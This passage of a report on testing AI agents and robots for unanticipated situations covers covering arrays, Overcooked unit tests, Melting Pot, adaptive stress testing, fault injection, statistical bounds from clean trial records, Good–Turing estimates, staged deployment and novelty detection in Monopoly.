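Ten conditions with two possible values each give 1,024 possible tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the conditions, and each choice has eight combinations of values, which makes 960 combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, shows that 13 tests can include all 960. The minimum is 12, according to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011), and 12 tests are also enough for eleven conditions. A twelfth condition raises the minimum to 15 and the number of possible tests to 4,096.

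To use the method, the hospital robot's engineers would take four steps:

1. List the conditions and partners, and divide each into a few values.
2. Decide how many factors to combine.
3. Generate the array with a program such as ACTS, which NIST gives away.
4. Run the robot once for each row and judge what it did.

The lift agent, the nurse and the visitor have five possible behaviours each, so a three-way array needs at least 5³ = 125 tests. Even if it needed twice that many, the robot could finish them in three and a half days, while testing all 128,000 combinations would take almost five years. The method also works for software versions. If the robot, the lift agent and the doors each have four versions in service, 16 tests can include every pair of versions, while testing every combination would take 64.

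Testing combinations of more factors catches more bugs but requires more tests. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. In a NASA database, single values triggered 67% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93%, and combinations of three to 98%. Random testing is simpler and soon covers most combinations, but it takes a long time to cover the last few. For ten factors with four values each, an array of 151 tests covers every combination of three, while random testing needs more than 900.

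The fourth step is often the hardest, because somebody has to know what the robot should have done. Software testers can look only for crashes, build a separate model that predicts the right result, or write into the program conditions that must always hold. In one smart card project, these conditions exposed 80% to 90% of errors. The robot's conditions could include limits such as "never stop on a route to the stairs while an alarm is sounding", which a program can check in every test.

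Covering arrays include combinations of factors that nobody considered, provided that every factor is on the engineers' list. NIST notes that this coverage depends on engineers having modelled the inputs properly, and suggests checking whether every branch of the program runs during the tests. If some branches never run, the list is probably missing something. This check is much less useful for a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations whatever its input.

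### Knott and colleagues' unit tests for Overcooked

Software developers write unit tests, which pair an unusual input with the output a correct program should give. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues adapted this idea to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. They first thought of odd situations, such as a partner who has stopped playing, and turned each into one or two exact positions in which any person could see what the agent should do. They then watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately strange ways, to find situations they had missed.

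The tests fall into three categories:

- **State robustness:** something about the kitchen is unusual. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter, and the agent should deliver it whoever its partner is.
- **Agent robustness:** the right response depends on the partner. If the partner insists on walking through the spot where the agent stands, the agent should move.
- **Agent robustness with memory:** the agent has to notice a pattern over time. If its partner stands still or moves at random, the agent should take over the partner's tasks.

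Ordinary software usually needs only one or two tests for each situation. But learned agents can change their behaviour because of irrelevant details, so the tests vary the starting positions of the cooks and objects. An agent's score is its average success rate across these variations.

To check that the tests were fair, they tried a planning agent, which lists the jobs to be done and works out how to do the next one. They also tested a version of the planner with settings that matched human play, and tested programs that imitated recorded games.

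| Agent | State | Agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Best imitators of human play | 21% | 45% | 29% |

None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%, and the most capable planner beat them in all three categories. The planner's results show that a program can pass most of the tests. But it scored 75% in the last category, the memory tests, even though it has almost no memory. It only detects when it has been stuck for some time, and then moves at random. An agent may therefore be able to pass some of the memory tests without remembering much about its partner.

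The researchers compared the tests with the usual measure, the average reward an agent earns with a set of partners. The two sometimes gave opposite results.

| Change in training | Effect on unit tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from positions in recorded human games | Mostly better | Unchanged with imitators as training partners, worse with planners |
| Train with one planner instead of one imitator | Better in unusual states, unless games already started from varied positions | Almost none |
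| Train with 20 imitators instead of one | Better | Better |
| Mix planners and imitators instead of using imitators only | About the same | Better |

Varied starting positions made agents more robust, but a developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected them. The comparison between the human-like planner and the imitators is an even clearer example. The planner's average reward was only about 8% higher (77.7 versus 71.8), but it passed 81% of the state tests and the imitators passed 21%. Average reward doesn't reveal such gaps because unusual positions seldom come up in ordinary games.

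Unit tests can check only for surprises that someone has imagined or seen, though these can include ones too rare to appear in a sample of games. Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They also left out situations where the right behaviour was debatable, though many surprises among people are of this kind. For example, when a visitor stops in front of the lift, the robot could reasonably wait, speak or go round him.

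### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Writing oddly behaved partners by hand is slow, but testers can use trained agents instead. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, is a collection of small simulated worlds, each with partners that are already trained. One world is a shared orchard similar to the one in the resilience experiments with vanishing apples.

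A developer may train agents in the empty world in any way that does not involve the partners reserved for testing. Each test then groups some of these agents with some of the reserved partners and records the average reward of the developer's agents. In some tests the developer's agents are the majority, and in others they are visitors among partners with established habits. The first version had more than 80 tests and revealed weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not shown.

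The method can reveal that an agent depends on its training partners' conventions, even if no tester could have described them. But the reserved partners can act only in ways the world allows. In the orchard, a partner can pick greedily but can't offer a trade if the programmers didn't include trading. Developers who test repeatedly with the same reserved partners may also start to design agents for them, so the tests gradually stop measuring how agents act with unfamiliar partners.

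Concordia, a DeepMind program for text simulations, allows a wider range of behaviour because agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language. A language model then decides what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. A simulated lift agent could therefore propose a trade that nobody had programmed.

In a 2024 contest, entrants wrote language-model agents for Concordia, and the organisers tested whether the agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling and collective action. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Newer models may do better. Concordia's game master can also introduce errors by accepting an implausible plan or losing track of earlier events, so an agent may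 succeed or fail for reasons that would not exist outside the simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Partners reserved for testing behave in their usual way and may never expose an agent's weakness. A search program can instead change the test after each run to bring the agent closer to failure. Researchers first used one such method, adaptive stress testing, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

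At each step of a run, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as how a pedestrian moves and how much noise the car's sensors pick up. A model gives the probability p of each choice. A run that ends in a collision scores the sum of log p over all its steps. A run without a collision also gets a large penalty, reduced if the car came close to a pedestrian. The program learns from these scores which disturbances to try next.

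Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program searches for the most likely way to make the car fail. Suppose one collision requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires two with a probability of 0.05 each. The first has a combined probability of 0.001 and a score of about −6.9, while the second has a combined probability of 0.0025 and a score of about −6.0. The program selects the second because its score is higher, and engineers should probably fix its cause first.

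Preferring likely failures also solves a problem with searching for bad partners. Knott and colleagues point out that an opponent with complete control of the other cook could make it stand at the delivery counter, so that no agent could score. Similarly, a visitor who blocked the lift doors all day would make any delivery robot fail, and the engineers would learn nothing from it. If the model gives such blocking a very low probability, the search tries other behaviour first. The results then depend on whether the model's probabilities are right.

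This kind of search is good at finding unfortunate timing, such as a pedestrian hesitating just as the sensors stop detecting her. It is less good at finding different kinds of failure, because it may keep returning to small variations of the same likely collision. It also cannot find a disturbance that the simulator does not contain.

### Background traffic that challenges a car

A search can show how a car might crash, but a regulator also wants to know how often it would. Simulating ordinary traffic answers this very slowly because dangerous moments are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create more of them.

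Most of the time, the simulated drivers follow a model of normal driving based on real data. At certain moments, the program makes one of them more likely than a real driver to make a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the test car. To compensate, it gives each resulting crash less weight. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated ones do so once in ten, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore correct on average for the traffic in the model.

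Learning when to take a risk was difficult for the program because nearly all the training data shows uneventful driving. The researchers removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, so the program learned only from situations where its choice mattered. They then drove a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

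Testers can then find rare sequences of familiar manoeuvres and estimate how often they cause a crash. But if the driving data contains no overturned lorry, the estimate will leave out crashes involving one, with no sign that they are missing. The method also assumes that other drivers treat the automated car like any other vehicle. If they learn that the car always gives way and cut in more often, the weights will be wrong.

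### Resilience testing with surrogate models

Training a search program takes many runs, and a program trained on one agent may be poor at finding the weaknesses of another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a surrogate, an existing agent that stands in for the one they want to test, and correct their predictions as they test the new agent.

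1. Run the surrogate many times and train a neural network to predict from the start of a run whether it will end in failure.
2. For one test in five, choose a starting situation at random. For the others, keep drawing situations until the network predicts a failure with a probability above 50%.
3. Run the new agent from there and record whether it fails.
4. After every 5,000 tests, train the network further on the new results.

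They tried this in three simulations: three agents chasing a fourth, three agents moving to three landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over rough ground. After 150,000 tests in each, they compared the network's predictions with a separate set of 200,000 results from the new agent. The table gives values before and after the tests.

| Simulation | Predicted failures that were real | Real failures that the network predicted |
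|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Moving to landmarks | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Walking | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

The network's warnings became more accurate in all three simulations, so fewer tests were wasted on situations that the agent could handle. But in two of them, the network detected a smaller share of the failures than before. A measure that combines results at every possible threshold improved in all three, so part of this loss comes from setting the threshold at 50%.

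When the researchers left the random tests out of the walking simulation, the network ended up predicting only 4% of the real failures, because it had concentrated on those already found. Random tests will eventually reach failures that the network never predicts, but this may take a long time. If such a failure occurs in one of every million ordinary situations, and one test in five is random, finding it will take five million tests on average.

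A second version is for testers who can do fewer runs. It combines three networks trained on different agents and learns how much weight to give each. After 10,000 tests, it predicted better than the first version in all three simulations. But one of the three networks had been trained on the agent under test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recognise a suitable network when it has one, which it would not have when testing a new lift agent.

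The method counts each run only as a success or a failure, so it doesn't measure whether an agent recovers from a disruption. "Resilience" in its name refers to how well the testing adjusts to different agents. The method can find starting situations that look harmless but lead to failure, as long as the simulator can produce them. In the landmark simulation, for example, every situation consists of the positions of three agents and three landmarks over the first five frames.

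### Is a defined space too small?

An engineer might object that none of these methods tests truly unanticipated situations. A person decided what each simulator can contain, so a search can only recombine things that person already thought of. Such testing might even be harmful, because a company that has run a million simulated deliveries may feel safe from surprises that the simulator could never have produced.

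But designers can know what a space of situations contains without knowing what will happen in it. The rules of Go define every possible position, and experts have studied the game for centuries, but an automated search still found the ring attack that beats KataGo. A simulator could likewise have contained every element of the Cruise collision, and a search can work without anyone knowing in advance which combination matters.

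The reply is a convincing reason to search, but it does not answer the objection about missing factors. Engineers can weaken that objection by widening the search space, as Concordia does with ordinary language. But a wider simulator is usually less accurate, so engineers have to check by hand whether each failure it produces could happen in a real hospital. A narrow simulator built from good measurements and a broad one that is often wrong are likely to find different failures.

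### Fault injection

Engineers can also test a real system by breaking part of it on purpose, which is called fault injection. They choose which component fails and how, but they don't have to predict the effects on the rest of the system. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are present to respond.

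The hospital could disable the robot's scanner, delay the lift agent's replies, corrupt part of the map, or make the lift agent confirm a booking without sending a lift. Before each test, the engineers would measure normal performance and decide when to stop the test. They would then introduce the fault during an ordinary delivery and record how long the robot takes to notice it, what it does next and whether it returns to normal once they remove the fault. Researchers who study teams of agents sometimes also test faulty partners by replacing a cooperative member with one that works against the others.

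Fault injection is particularly good at exposing connections that nobody knew about. A backup scanner may turn out to use the same power supply as the main one, or a robot's call for help may travel over the network that has just failed. A simulator would reveal such connections only if its builder had known about them.

Test results depend heavily on which faults the testers choose. Most language models coped well with the tool failures in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but a believable wrong answer from a tool would probably have been harder to handle than an error message. Single faults may also be too easy, since real events often cause several at once. If the robot has 40 components that can each fail in three ways, there are 120 single faults but 7,020 pairs from different components. A covering array could pack many pairs into each test, but one fault can hide another. For example,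 a robot with a dead scanner stops at once, so the test can't show how it would handle a corrupted map.

Many surprises involve no fault. When nurses stop looking before they push a bed through a junction, every component still works as its maker intended, so disabling components one at a time would never reveal the danger.

### Errors that come from simulated people

Most automated tests of an agent among people use programs that imitate people, and these programs make mistakes too. Knott and colleagues trained their imitators on about 30 recorded games per kitchen. An imitator does roughly what a person did when its position resembles one in the recordings. But a small mistake can take it into an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make another. An ordinary person in that position would notice the soup on the counter and deliver it. The imitator's errors build up, which probably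 explains why the imitators passed only 21% of the state tests.

A planner that mimics people has the opposite problem, because its behavior is too sensible. The researchers made it hesitate and sometimes take a poor route, but it always picks a job from a list they wrote. No setting will make it leave the kitchen to answer the telephone or rearrange the plates because they look untidy. Simulated customers based on language models may also be unrealistic, if they explain their problems more clearly or patiently than real customers do.

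A simulated person can make a good agent fail a test, for example by mistakenly freezing in a doorway. Engineers can catch this error by repeating the failed test with a real person. A simulated person who is too predictable can let a bad agent pass, which is more dangerous because few engineers investigate a test that the agent passed.

Tests can also have the same flaws as training. Knott and colleagues measured agents' average reward with ten imitators and ten planners. Agents trained with a mixture of imitators and planners earned more than agents trained with imitators only, but the improvement came entirely from one of the four kitchens. The researchers think the mixture most likely helped because the test partners were the same kind of mixture. They trained the test imitators on different recordings from those used for the training partners. This kept agents from meeting exact copies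 of their training partners, but both groups of imitators still had the weaknesses of the method used to make them.

Engineers can at least check a simulated nurse against records of real ones, including how often they pause, change their minds or ignore the robot. When Knott and colleagues fitted their planner to human games, it paused on about 60% of time steps, averaged over the kitchens. An agent tested only with partners that never pause would have no practice with one of the most common things people do. Records of people working with each other are an imperfect guide, since people may treat a robot differently from a colleague.

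### Open-ended trials with people

Real people in a test can behave in ways that nobody has listed, programmed or recorded. In an open-ended trial, the organisers decide who takes part, for how long and what the agent may do, but they don't script the encounters. The study in which twenty researchers tried to break six language-model agents was a hostile trial of this type. A hospital would also want a friendly one, in which staff and visitors go about their day.

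Such trials are better at finding failures than at measuring them. In early experiments with human partners, Knott and colleagues found that differences between people made it very hard to compare agents without an enormous number of games. These differences matter much less when the aim is to discover a failure, because one clear recording is enough. Rare failures are still easy to miss. In the TALENTS experiment, 119 people each played one round with the new agent, so a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 rounds would have had an 11% chance of appearing at all.

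Some problems also appear only in longer trials. A visitor who films the robot or a child who climbs on it may turn up on the first day, but the nurses needed about a month to learn that the robot always gives way, so a one-week trial would end before they became careless. Trials with groups who use the building differently, such as night staff, cleaners and patients in wheelchairs, are likely to reveal more than the same number of hours with one group.

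Trials must be safe, which limits what they can test. A hospital can't hold a real evacuation just to see whether its robot blocks the stairs. It can run a drill with volunteers and give someone a button that stops the robot, but the volunteers know there is no fire, and people may take more risks near a robot when a supervisor is watching it. Judging how much a trial without accidents proves is a separate, statistical problem.

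Engineers can use what they learn from trials with people to improve the other tests. Knott and colleagues, for example, played with their agents and turned what they saw into new unit tests. If the children's ward holds a party during the trial, the engineers can add balloons to the covering array, write a test in which one drifts in front of the scanner, and let the search program choose its path. The nurses' carelessness at junctions is harder to reproduce. The engineers would need to simulate a nurse who gradually learns what to expect from the robot, and they would have to compare the simulation with real nurses again after each change to how the robot drives.

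## What do test results say about situations that were never tested?

Suppose the hospital's robot makes 300 deliveries in a trial without a failure. The manager wants to know how often it will fail next year, when it will meet people and software that were not in the trial. Statisticians can give her a fairly exact answer if next year resembles the trial, but a much weaker one if it does not.

### The rule of three

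Let p be the unknown chance that a delivery fails. If deliveries are independent of one another and p stays the same, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. The upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
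3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 deliveries without a failure, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 50 deliveries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every two days on average. To lower that upper limit to one failure in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 deliveries without a failure. If one of the 300 deliveries had failed, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

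This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for doctors, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The note warns surgeons not to assume a technique is safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Here, "95% confident" means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such trials would end without a failure. The probability that the rate is below 1% could differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the trial.

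The limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations. For instance, if porters fail on 0.8% of deliveries, a manager who treats the 1% limit as the robot's actual failure rate will keep the porters, although the robot may be far more reliable.

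The rule also applies only to trials that resemble ordinary use. Three hundred runs from a covering array or a search program would not qualify, because those methods are designed to produce unusual situations.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

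Less severe events take less driving to measure because they are more common. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But if the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Safety is harder to measure in safer cars because there are fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

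In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years and 275 million would take just over five months. Fleets have grown since 2016, when every known fleet had fewer than 100 cars. Cruise's 2023 recall covered 950 cars, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving the public in 10 US cities by early 2026.

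A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same number of miles. Driving that much amounts to deploying the cars before the test is finished, and other road users bear the risk in the meantime. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, an average of three people would die in 275 million miles, and 96 in 8.8 billion.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, defended the calculation in the same discussion. He agreed that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and the roads don't change. But he thought it useful to check a claim under the most favorable assumptions, because a claim that fails even then is clearly overoptimistic.

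### How much depends on prior confidence

Strigini's own objection is that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. He and his co-authors, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore combine the mileage with the confidence that engineers had before road testing. Let θ be their confidence that the car already meets an ambitious target, such as a hundredth of the human death rate. If it misses the target, the method assumes the least favourable possibility, which is a death rate just above the human one, since that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

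n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε),

where p is the human death rate per mile, ε is the target, and 19 to 1 are the odds that correspond to 95%.

| Confidence in the target before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The figures for 10% and 90% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. Engineers who are already 95% sure need no driving, so at the lower end of the table the conclusion comes mostly from their prior confidence.

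Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also look at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. This approach is reasonable for a stopping mechanism but harder to apply when the safe response depends on other agents, as it did for Cruise's taxi.

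### Estimating the chance of something new

The manager may also want to know how often the robot will meet a type of situation missing from its records, whether or not it fails. The Good–Turing estimate of this frequency can be calculated without a list of the missing types.

Suppose the robot has logged 10,000 deliveries, the engineers have sorted them by type of situation, and 120 types appear exactly once. If the engineers compared each delivery with the other 9,999, only the 120 deliveries whose type appears once would have no match. A delivery picked at random from the log thus has a 120/10,000 = 1.2% chance of being a type not found in the rest of the log, and the next real delivery should have about the same chance of being a new type. At 50 deliveries a day, the robot would meet about four new types a week.

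The estimate is valid only if the next delivery comes from the same mix of situations as those in the log. It also requires an agreed way of sorting situations into types. If the engineers record the exact minute and the name of everyone in the corridor, every delivery is its own type and the estimate is 100%, but if they record only the floor, it soon falls to zero. A sensible rule is to put two situations in the same type only if the robot should respond to them in the same way, but this requires knowing which differences matter. For example, engineers who file evacuees and visitors together under "lobby crowded" will not count the first evacuation as new.

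A new type need not be dangerous. The choir in the foyer would count too.

### Böhme's species of software behaviour

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds vast numbers of randomly altered inputs to other software. The paper compared this to ecologists catching insects in a rainforest and estimating how many species they have missed. Its "species" were the different paths an input can take through the code, with crashes counted separately.

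He ran a fuzzer on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths that exactly one input had taken. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

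No input had caused a crash, so any crash would have been a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the chance that it produces a new species. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme replies that testing can show their absence with a likelihood that testers can estimate.

However, the limit covers only inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files, so it does not apply to an attacker who uses a different method. The hospital would have the same problem with a simulator, where a Good–Turing estimate of zero could simply mean that the simulator had no new situations left to produce.

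The fuzzer was not a stable source of inputs either, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. In one run, it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. A related method of extrapolation predicted 71.7% after fifteen, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptation, though most of his other predictions were within a percentage point. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later developed estimates that allow for such adaptation. They could do so because a fuzzer has rules for choosing inputs that they could study, and the hospital has no such rules for its nurses.

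### What changing partners do to the bound

Suppose 2% of next year's encounters involve a kind of partner that was absent from the 300 trials, such as a lift agent that negotiates. For the other 98%, the failure rate is below 1%. The trials give no information about the new partner, so they cannot rule out that the robot fails every time it meets one. The limit on the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%,

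or about 3%. More trials with the old partners hardly help.

| Clean trials with familiar partners | Limit with no new partners | Limit if 2% of encounters are new | Limit if 10% are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

A failure rate of 100% is pessimistic but not absurd, since the Go program KataGo lost nearly every game to the attacker trained against it. Once a partner looks for the robot's weaknesses, a failure rate averaged over ordinary encounters is a poor guide to how often the robot will fail.

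A Good–Turing estimate can't supply the 2%, because it covers only partners that were already around and happened not to turn up. If a single kind of partner had made up 2% of encounters during the trial, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row would have been 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. It is much more likely that such a partner arrived afterwards or that the testers kept it out. In either case, the log has no trace of it, so the hospital has to learn about it another way, for example by asking the lift company what it plans to release.

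Repeated use of the same partner also reduces the number of independent trials. All 300 deliveries may have used one version of one lift agent. They show how the robot copes with that version, but are closer to a single trial of how it copes with lift agents in general. If the manufacturer has records of no failures at five hospitals, each with a different lift agent, the sample size for that broader question is five. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of similar lift agents that would cause trouble, even if each hospital has logged thousands of deliveries.

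A robot's clean record can make the people around it careless, as with the nurses at the junctions. The record then comes from a time when the nurses were more careful than they are now.

Some of the old evidence can carry over if there is reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that moves to a second city after driving 69 million miles without a death in the first, where engineers began with 90% confidence that it would meet its safety target. If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the 90% confidence applied only to the first city. The same calculation covers a new version of the car, and it could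 presumably cover a new version of the lift agent. Doubt about whether a new partner is worse can therefore require more testing than the original approval did.

### Safety arguments and staged deployment

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that the uncertainty is too great to justify such deployment. It proposes that developers rely on a combination of validation, rigorous engineering, feedback after deployment and a safety culture.

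Engineers often set out such reasoning in a structured safety argument, a document that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a version for AI called a reliability case. It defines what counts as a failure, states the conditions in which the claim holds, presents the tests and field monitoring, and lists the events that require new evidence. In their view, evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. For the hospital's robot, the list of events should also include the introduction of a new lift agent.

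The developer then deploys the system in stages, so that exposure grows only as fast as the evidence. As a simple rule, the hospital could allow another n/3 deliveries after n clean ones before the next review. Even if the failure rate were as high as the rule of three allows, each stage would cause about one failure on average. Starting from 300 clean deliveries, the robot would reach about 3,000 after eight clean stages. If the lift agent changed, the count for trips by lift would restart. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more careful Bayesian version, confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of how long the system will run without failing.

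Monitoring must record enough detail for this to work. A safety monitor can fail by stopping a car needlessly or by letting it drive on when it should stop. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log counts failures without distinguishing these two types, even people who try to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

Apparent trends in test results can also be unreliable. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. After allowing for this, the fall was indistinguishable from no change. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI did fall.

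### The resilience engineers' objection

Resilience engineers doubt that even careful analysis of a system's past successes can show that it is ready for surprises. Woods argues that readiness depends on earlier investment, which a failure rate does not measure.

Woods says organisations dismiss the need for such investment on three grounds, all of which he considers wrong: that surprises are rare, that their record is improving, or that people responded badly only because they broke the rules. His example is NASA, whose systems he describes as increasingly brittle under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", before three failures in space exploration in 1999 and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The example is suggestive, but he presents it in slides without figures, and it is easier to call a system brittle after it has failed.

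Supporters of staged deployment could accept much of this. They do not claim that a clean record covers new conditions, and they monitor the system because they expect to be wrong sometimes. They disagree with resilience engineers about what a clean record justifies. Under a staged plan, 3,000 clean deliveries might be enough to withdraw the technician who watches the robot at night. A resilience engineer would object that the technician helps keep the hospital ready for surprises, and that 3,000 deliveries without her help are no evidence that the staff can handle the next surprise without her.

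Woods's objection is strongest where partners change quickly, because the statistical limit is weakest there. But the objection doesn't establish how many technicians the hospital should keep, and no hospital can afford unlimited preparation. Staged deployment at least provides a rule for when to expand and when to stop.

### What would count as evidence for each view

People can check whether staged deployment works. If developers publish a 95% upper limit on the failure rate before each stage, the actual rate should exceed it in no more than about one stage in twenty. The informative stages are those in which a partner changed. Evidence for the approach would be that monitoring usually detected the new partner and triggered a review before anyone was hurt. Repeated serious failures in conditions that the safety argument was supposed to cover would count against it.

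Researchers could test the resilience engineers' view by checking whether readiness predicts anything that the past record does not. They could take hospitals whose robots have similar failure rates, score each hospital's readiness, for example through unannounced exercises devised by outsiders, and then wait for real surprises. If hospitals with better scores lost less and recovered sooner, that would be good evidence for Woods's view. If past failure rates predicted the outcomes equally well, there would be little reason to pay for the exercises.

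A single hospital would meet too few serious surprises to make this comparison. A manufacturer with robots in 200 hospitals could make it, provided staff reported the surprises they handled well and not just those that ended in an incident.

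## What lets an agent recover when its plan no longer fits the situation?

Resilience engineers say that a good record does not make a system ready for surprises. During the fire drill, the hospital robot waited among visitors for a lift that wasn't coming. To recover, it would have needed to notice that its plan had stopped working, get out of people's way, find another way to deliver its samples, and return to ordinary work once the lifts ran again. Most of the experimental evidence is about the first step, noticing that a plan has stopped working.

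### Hidden rule changes in Monopoly

An agent can notice a surprise by comparing what happens with what it expected. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this ability by changing the rules of games, including Monopoly, and other simulated tasks without warning. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) says the programme focused on novelty that violates an agent's assumptions about the world, including those about other agents. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the testers kept the changes secret from developers, and each agent had to signal once it was confident that something had changed.

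*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that predicts the state of the board after each move. Suppose a player with $500 pays a fine to leave jail. The agent expects the usual $50 fine to leave her with $450, but sees $477. It then tries every fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 fits, and uses that figure in its planning.

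An independent team tested this agent with more than 60 rule changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected nearly all the changes. It missed a fifth of the hardest changes to the relations between properties, because some of these show only when a player takes a particular action. For example, a rule might affect only a player who owns all the expensive green properties, so an agent that never acquires them would have no failed prediction to learn from.

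Noticing changes also helped the agent win more games. In the developers' own tests, it won 82% of games after changes to relations, compared with 68% for a version that could not detect or adapt to novelty. After changes to how players interact, the agent won 90% and the other version won 73%.

However, an agent can detect a change and still play badly, or miss it and play well. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports independent tests of an earlier agent. It detected 48% of the hardest new kinds of objects and actions, twice the share of any rival, but won only 29% of its games after they were introduced, while the best rival won 43%. It detected 32% of the hardest changes to the board's layout, but won 82% of its games after those changes, more than the 76% it had won under the normal rules.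 Some changes probably made little difference to the best strategy.

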